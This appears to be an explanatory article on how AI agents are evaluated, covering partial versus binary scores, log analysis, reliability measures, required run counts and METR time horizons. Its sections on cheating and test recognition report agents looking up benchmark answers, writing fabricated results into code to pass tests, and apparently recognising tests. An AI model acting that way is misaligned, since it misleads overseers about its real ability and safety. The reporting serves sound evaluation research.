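According to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best binary score, 20.6%, and a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks it did not complete, on which it earned about 43% of the available credit on average.

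Now suppose another developer announces a score of 72.6% for its own model, and this score is based on partial credit. It should be compared with 54.8%. Comparing it with 20.6% would make the model look more than three times as good. Readers also can't tell from the score how many tasks the model completed. It could have completed 72.6% of them and made no progress on the rest, or done nearly three-quarters of the work on every task and finished none.

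The gap between partial score and completion rate is especially wide on long tasks. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95% but it would complete only about 25% of tasks. Real checkpoints are far from independent. If they were independent, an agent with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% would complete almost no tasks. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports that completion fell towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stayed high.

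Partial credit helps developers see whether an agent is improving before it can finish any tasks. For someone who wants to delegate the work, the binary score is usually more relevant, because an expense claim that the agent prepared but never submitted won't be reimbursed. Even two binary scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* covers 82 tasks from the August 2026 release, while *LongHorizon-Harness* covers all 108 from the June release and lets the agent type commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard.

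### What the logs revealed behind the scores

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton, was partly an attempt to find out what scores leave out. Its software runs different agents on different benchmarks through a common interface and records the model calls, costs and full trajectories. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, using more than one harness for some of them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs at a total cost of about $40,000. Running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

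The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for people to read, so the team used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search trajectories for behaviour the researchers describe. The most detailed analysis covered 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench (research on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results).

It found passes that the agents had not earned. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answer online. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests.

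Some of the failures would matter much more than others outside a test. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. Benchmarks for web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that leaks a user's card details and to one that declines to answer.

Many failures had causes outside the model. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, UK AISI reports that virtual machine faults affected 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed, though the tasks were still solvable by other means. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find an answer, but the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader counted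 as a wrong answer.

The team also threw out some of its own results because of what it found in the logs. A harness that came with τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among the examples it showed the model, and the team discovered this only after paying for the runs.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also reports that agents which explicitly checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since results may be easier to check on easier tasks.

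Docent, the log-reading tool, can make mistakes too. HAL's researchers read a sample of the trajectories it flagged. This shows how often the flags were wrong, but not how many cases Docent missed. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools need to be evaluated themselves.

This matters for rare behaviour. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a forbidden payment, and the tool finds 80 of them but also flags 2% of the other runs, which adds 198 false alarms. A person who reads all 278 flagged runs will find the 80 real cases, but 20 more remain among the 9,722 unread runs, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain only about one. For rare and serious actions, code that searches for the action itself, such as any payment to an unapproved account, is therefore better whenever the harness records the action reliably.

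### Cheating

*Cheating* here means earning the grade without doing the work, by a route the task's author did not intend. Motive is not part of the definition, so an agent can cheat without any sign that it is trying to deceive anyone. Both conditions must hold, so an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected way has not cheated. An agent that skips a recommended lookup because it already knows the answer may have broken a rule of procedure without cheating.

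A grader rewards cheating when it checks something that normally accompanies the work but that the agent can produce without doing the work. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the points along the way, so a driving route through the same points would pass. Similarly, the made-up results in HAL's logs passed because the tests checked the output and not the calculation behind it.

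The clearest sign in a trajectory that an agent took a shortcut is often a result that appears although the agent never opened the data or ran the analysis. Other signs are visiting a page that contains the answers or changing a file that the task gave no reason to touch. The trajectory is less helpful when a model learned the answer in training, because an agent that writes down a remembered solution may look much like one that solved the problem quickly.

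OSWorld 2.0's developers looked for loopholes before release by reviewing tasks by hand, having coding agents write adversarial tests, and reading trial runs by several strong agents. They also looked for correct work that the graders would mark down, for example because of harmless formatting differences. Both searches are necessary because a stricter check that closes a loophole can also fail more honest runs.

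When evaluators find cheating after the runs are over, they should normally count those runs as failures and publish how many there were. If they remove those runs from the total instead, the score measures only how often the agent succeeds when it doesn't cheat. That can overstate the ability of an agent that cheats mostly on tasks it can't do.

### When the agent recognises a test

A trajectory sometimes shows that the model has recognised that it is being tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents searched the website Hugging Face for the benchmark, which suggests that they had recognised the test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result no longer describes how it behaves in real use.

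Suppose the airline's agent issues forbidden refunds in 10% of the runs it treats as real and 2% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises half of the test runs, the evaluator will measure 6%. If it recognises all of them, the evaluator will measure 2%, and the airline will see five times as many forbidden refunds as it expected.

UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly because they may make a model less likely to detect that it is in a simulation. Evaluators can also search the trajectories for remarks about being tested and compare the agent's behaviour in runs with and without such remarks. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the less realistic tasks may also be easier and a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

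## Measuring reliability across repeated and altered runs

An airline's AI agent might handle a refund request correctly on Monday and get the same request wrong on Tuesday, so testing it on only one of those days would give a misleading result. Evaluators therefore repeat each task. They also change details that should not matter, such as the customer's wording, and check whether the agent still succeeds.

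Some of the variation is deliberate, because a model normally picks each word with some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. Setting it to zero doesn't make runs identical. Rabanser and colleagues list other causes, including rounding in the servers' arithmetic and changes in how many requests the servers process together. One different word can lead to a different tool call, which changes the rest of the run.

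### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench.

To estimate them, the evaluator runs the task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Now imagine drawing k of those n recorded runs at random. C(n, k) is the number of different ways to draw them, C(c, k) is the number of draws that contain only successes, and C(n−c, k) is the number that contain only failures. (C(a, b) is zero when b is larger than a.) This gives:

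- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Every set contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks.

Cubing the observed success rate of 80%, which gives 51.2%, is a method that overestimates pass^3 on average. If an agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^3 is 51.2%. The counting formula averages exactly that, while cubing the rate observed in five runs averages about 58.5%.

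The success rate alone is not enough to measure an agent's reliability. For example, two hypothetical agents both succeed in 80% of runs on ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
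| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |

The erratic agent is better if a check, as a thorough set of software tests might be, can separate good results from bad ones, because three attempts will nearly always produce a solution. Retrying doesn't work for refunds, where the first attempt may already have paid the wrong person. The steady agent suits the airline better, provided that staff can identify the two kinds of request it gets wrong and handle those themselves.

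pass^k is easy to misread as the chance of serving k customers in a row without a mistake. If three customers arrive with requests drawn at random from the ten tasks, both agents have the same 51.2% chance of serving all three correctly. The difference between the agents appears when the same request comes back. Customers who ask the steady agent for the same thing all get the same result, while the erratic agent may refund one and refuse the next.

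### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and adapted four recurring concerns to agents. *Consistency* means behaving the same way under the same conditions. *Robustness* means coping with changed conditions. *Predictability* means that the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. *Safety*, which they define narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

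Engineers have a stricter definition: the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it can't yet apply to agents. Nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, an agent may receive almost any request, and the websites and tools around it keep changing. They offer twelve measures as a practical substitute, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

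| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's observed success rate |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average divergence between two runs' shares of each action type |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between two runs, as a share of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
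| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, over groups of runs with similar confidence |
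| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation in each run that broke a rule |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions, for a total of 955 runs per model. The team then reworded each task in five ways, injected faults into tool calls and changed the format of the data. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, and GPT-4o checked the trajectories for broken rules.

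### Consistency

The outcome formula gives 1 to a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 to a task on which it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 on all ten tasks. The erratic agent's true score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

With only five runs per task, however, the erratic agent scores about 0.49 on average. A short series of runs often gives the same result every time by luck, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. On average, the score is too high by 4q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true success rate and n is the number of runs. For an agent that succeeds half the time, that is 0.2 with five runs and 0.01 with a hundred. Evaluators can remove this bias by using 1 − 4p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1) instead, where p is the observed success rate, although this can give a negative score for an individual task.

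The current formula corrects a mistake in the first preprint, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. The earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five counted the same as two in five. Four readers independently reported the mistake. The team chose the new formula to describe the runs it had observed, not to estimate what would happen over many more, so the upward bias remains.

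An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds in 16.7% of runs and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71. The harness can contribute to consistent failures. In earlier runs, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task that included an Excel file, and the formula would count those failures as perfectly consistent. The team has since fixed the fault.

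Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents that can solve a task often do not solve it on every run. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately.

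The two measures of the agent's path can give different scores for the same pair of runs. Suppose the airline's agent looks up a booking, asks for confirmation, cancels the booking and issues a refund. In a second run, it asks for confirmation before looking up the booking, then continues as before. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the measure of mix gives 1. The measure of order gives 0.5, because turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions.

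All 15 agents score higher for consistency in the mix of their actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable planning. But a varied path can be good, as in the example, and an agent that tries several approaches may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. The researchers accept this and suggest leaving path consistency out of the score when variety is useful and keeping it where auditors need a repeatable procedure. For the airline, a direct check that confirmation came before cancellation would probably be more informative than either measure.

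Resource use also varied between runs, with scores of 0.68 to 0.81 corresponding to a typical spread of roughly 21% to 39% of the average. It was less predictable on GAIA than on the other set of tasks, and for most models the spread grew with difficulty. Many of the Claude and Gemini models took far more actions on hard tasks.

### Robustness

If an agent's accuracy is 80% with the original instructions and 68% with reworded ones, its prompt robustness is 0.85. The team used GPT-4o to reword the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In τ-bench, the simulated customer wrote in a matching style for the rest of the conversation.

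Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard, so some agents lose almost a quarter of their successes when the wording changes. But some rewordings also change the difficulty of the task. One sample GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps of reasoning. Other rewordings may have lost information that the agent needed. Because the scores reflect some changes in difficulty as well as sensitivity to style, anyone interpreting them should read the reworded tasks before blaming the agent.

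Agents seemed to cope much better with real technical failures than with changes in phrasing, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for handling faults, and most also did well when the team renamed data fields or changed a time from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

The fault test may have been mild. It triggers a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, on 20% of calls. In the team's published pseudocode, the software retries the call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The first retry has a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 50% and the third 70%, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the real code works the same way, the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls, and sees none in about four in five runs of ten calls.

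The pseudocode also never simulates a case where an action is carried out but the reply is lost. This was the dangerous case in the airline example, where a timeout left it unclear whether the cancellation had gone through, and retrying the refund could have paid the customer twice. An airline would have to add this fault to its own test to see how its agent handles it.

### Predictability

After each run, the harness prompted the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it had succeeded. Many of the more elaborate ways to estimate confidence require access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't normally give customers.

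One agent can do better than another on *calibration* but worse on *discrimination*. Suppose two agents each handle ten refund requests and get eight right. The first states 80% confidence every time. The second states 95% confidence on the eight it gets right and 60% on the two it gets wrong.

| | Says 80% every time | Says 95% or 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
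| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The 0.50 comes from the usual convention of counting a tie as half. The first agent has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which refunds to check. With the second agent, they can check everything below 90% and catch both mistakes. The Brier score combines the two properties, and Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability.

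Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models and is particularly good in Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On the dashboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which fifth of its results to reject.

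There is a simple baseline for the Brier score. Someone who knows an agent's average success rate, a, could state that figure for every run and score 1 − a(1 − a). For an agent with 80% accuracy, this gives 0.84. Only three of the 15 agents on the dashboard beat their own baseline, assuming that the dashboard averages accuracy and Brier scores in the same way. For the other 12, an evaluator's record of past results would have been a better guide than the agent's opinion of its own work. (A combination of the two might do better still.)

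### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

On τ-bench, the judge checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which is relevant to an airline considering letting an agent issue refunds unsupervised.

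The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. If it were included, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% could offset that harm with good calibration. They treat any deterioration in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint.

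The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. That agent would score 0.99, even though an airline using it to serve 10,000 customers a month would have about 100 catastrophes. One agent on the dashboard scores 0.97 for safety, though the judge found violations in about 6% of its runs. It is better to read the two components separately and look at the worst cases individually.

The severity figures need particular care because the judge's instructions and the scoring formula classify errors differently. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions define 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposing personal data. The formula counts that range as medium and gives it half the maximum weight. Even with this lenient conversion, ten of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or lower on the dashboard, which means that their violations averaged at least half the maximum severity.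 This seems inconsistent with the paper's description of harm scores as generally high. The paper lists reliance on a language model as judge among its limitations and describes plans to check the safety measures against human reviewers.

### Has reliability improved?

The overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on the dashboard, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues report that accuracy has risen steadily over two years of model releases, while reliability has improved only slightly, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability also grew more slowly than their accuracy.

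Part of this contrast comes from how accuracy and reliability are scored. An agent that fails most tasks can still score close to 1 for robustness, because it has few successes to lose. Even the least accurate agent has an overall reliability of 0.69, so reliability has much less room to improve than accuracy. Comparisons between successive models are more persuasive. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

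Those two models are among the newest on the dashboard, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team added all four for the final version of the paper, since the preprint covered models only up to January 2026. The dashboard lists no newer models, so its results don't directly cover any released after May 2026. For the final version, the team also closed three routes to the GAIA answers: a file containing the correct answer in a folder the agent could open, a file path that revealed the benchmark's name, and websites with copies of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time would seem both accurate and consistent, so the new results are more trustworthy than the old ones.

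An agent that succeeded every time would also be consistent, so some people doubt that reliability needs separate measurement. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it. By the outcome formula, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96 at 99% accuracy, so measuring it adds little. At 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, and no agent on the dashboard exceeds 80%. Robustness remains informative even at very high accuracy, because a perfect score with one set of wordings doesn't guarantee success with another.

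The study's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. It covers two benchmarks and uses a single harness for each. Another harness, such as one that checks the database before every action, might improve consistency without changing the model. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The scores so far apply only to the agents and tasks tested. They don't establish how reliable a model is in general, and the airline can't use them in place of trials with its own agent.

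### How many runs are enough

Suppose the airline's agent handles 20 test requests without a mistake. Even an agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same, because 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. After n runs without a failure, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit, called the one-sided 95% upper bound, is 13.9% for 20 runs. The quick approximation 3/n gives 15%.

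The same formula gives the number of runs that a reliability claim requires:

| Claim to support, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Succeeds at least 90% of the time | 29 |
| Succeeds at least 95% of the time | 59 |
| Succeeds at least 99% of the time | 299 |
| Succeeds at least 99.9% of the time | 2,995 |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 independent runs if none fail, and 473 if one does. Evaluators should choose the number of runs in advance, because if they keep testing until the result looks good, they can get that result by luck.

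These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the tested requests resemble those the agent will receive in service. Repeating a few requests many times violates the first condition. If the airline runs ten requests 30 times each and sees no failures, it has 300 successful runs but has learned about only ten requests. In the worst case, where each request always gives the same result, the 300 runs are equivalent to ten successes in ten, and the failure rate on new requests could still be as high as 26%.

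Testing an agent on more tasks gives a better estimate of how often it will fail on new ones, but repeated runs of the same task are needed to tell whether it behaves consistently. An evaluator with 300 runs to use might run each of 100 tasks three times. That is enough to estimate pass^3 but not pass^5, which needs at least five runs per task.

Serious violations are especially hard to rule out by testing. The Princeton team's 26 airline tasks, with five runs each, give 130 runs per model under normal conditions. An agent that broke no rules in any of them could still break a rule in 2.3% of runs, even if all 130 were independent. If repeated runs of a task added no information, the figure would be 11%. Showing that a catastrophic refund happens less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 ordinary runs without one, more than a tester could afford. To get that assurance, the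 airline would need its own software to limit what the agent can pay out.

### Repeated answers to simple questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 elementary questions, some with images. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers measured whether models answered correctly across both repeated attempts and the versions in a family.

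The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100% on *family pass@4*, which requires at least one success, but they averaged 85.8% on *family pass^4*, which requires consistent success. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped far less than it did with text and symbols.

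These figures don't show how often models fail on simple questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. The researchers also looked for questions where a failure would seem absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the many easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time.

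The selection also complicates comparisons over time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over six months. The researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026 using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A newer model would have some advantage even if it were no better overall, because the researchers didn't select questions that it had failed.

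Kelly and colleagues left out tools and harnesses so that the results would reflect the model alone. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify than in the Princeton study, where the harness, the simulated customer or a broken website could be responsible. But it also gives the agent no opportunity to recover from a mistake. An agent that misreads a number on a screen may notice the error when the next page rejects the number, or it may pay the wrong amount. The exam can show that the misreading is likely, but the airline would still have to run the whole task repeatedly to find out whether the agent catches it.

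## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so an agent that scores 80% on easy tasks may be less capable than one that scores 60% on hard tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

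### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their tasks came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 new ones that take people very little time. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can grade all of them. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest, which is to write a program that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

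METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

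METR then chooses a harness using a small separate set of tasks and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs that earned the grade by cheating instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), because success there is four times as likely as failure. The two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

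METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, which makes b roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model will succeed on about 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

The horizon is not how long the agent runs, since METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It is also not how long someone can leave an agent unattended. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an airline agent that answers customers all night has done many short tasks.

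### The record from 2019 to 2026

On the original set of tasks, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds and GPT-4 (March 2023) one of about five minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's result for GPT-5 (August 2025) as 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR changed the measurement twice in early 2026. In January it introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. Reports of a time horizon should therefore include the date and version of the estimate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes when METR (2026) released the new ones, and it has been about 4.9 hours since the correction.

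Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists corrected values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals. The fourth column divides the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon:

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% | 95% interval, 50% horizon | 95% interval, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min |
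| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 0.23 | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 0.16 | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 0.18 | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of these models. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so the order of the estimates also depends on which success rate is used.

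METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is the newest figure, but it is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval.

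Estimates of the growth rate differ mainly because they cover different periods:

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Data behind it | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models since 2019, original tasks | 3.4 times |
| 196 days | Models since 2019, old and new tasks combined, before the correction | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | 6.9 times |
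| 89 days | Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction | 17 times |
| About 3.6 months | November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 10 times |

The 89-day figure is probably a little too fast, because the correction lowered the horizons of recent models. (Some news reports of the November update say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper gave about seven, with a possible acceleration since 2024.)

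The 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the original data, but it lags behind. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has an 80% horizon of about three hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives roughly the same figure for the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

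In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves: an agent has the same chance of failing for good in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Errors then compound over minutes in the same way as they compound over steps. The agent has a half-life h, like a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

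Ord's model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because setting the chance of success to 80% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with a predicted 93 or so, and its actual ratio was 0.09. GPT-5's 80% horizon on the same tasks was 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. All six ratios in the table of corrected values are also below 0.32. These are not independent tests, because the agents attempted the same tasks, but the predicted ratio was too high each time.

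One possible reason is that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. An agent might be most likely to go wrong while working out what the task requires, and unlikely to once it has a sound plan. Analysts have tested this with Weibull curves, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The models' values imply an 80% horizon of 0.15 to 0.28 times the 50% horizon, which fits five of the six models in the table. Ord accepted this evidence in 2026 and wrote that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

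Ord may have conceded too much. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that horizon curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 50 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 22 minutes and to 50% at about 2 hours 27 minutes, so the ratio of the two times is 0.15. The risk seems to decline only because the tasks the agent finds hard account for most of the early failures. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

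Tasks of similar length differ in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

Measurement errors may also exaggerate the gap. If the recorded human times are wrong, some hard tasks are counted as short, which flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons. A broken short task that no agent can pass has the same effect. For Opus 4.5, the new tasks and the corrected fit raised the ratio from 0.09 to 0.17 without any change in the agent.

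The low ratios are therefore evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. To test that, evaluators need to run the same task repeatedly and record when each run goes wrong. They can then compare the risk early and late in one task, without mixing easy tasks with hard ones. If the risk does fall, a supervisor could concentrate on the early part of a long run.

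### When the tasks run out

The method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as ones it passes. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the enlarged set had relatively few that the latest models could not do. The tasks therefore put a reasonable lower limit on Opus 4.6's horizon but hardly any upper limit, so its interval runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

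Long tasks are also expensive to time, since each attempt may take a professional days. When too few people have finished a task, METR has to estimate its length, so lengths are least certain for the long tasks needed to test the newest agents.

In June 2026, METR measured the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure counts those runs as failures. The highest is at least 24 times as long, which equals about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Results can be this fragile when only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, because changing the grade on some of them can move that point far beyond the longest task in the set.

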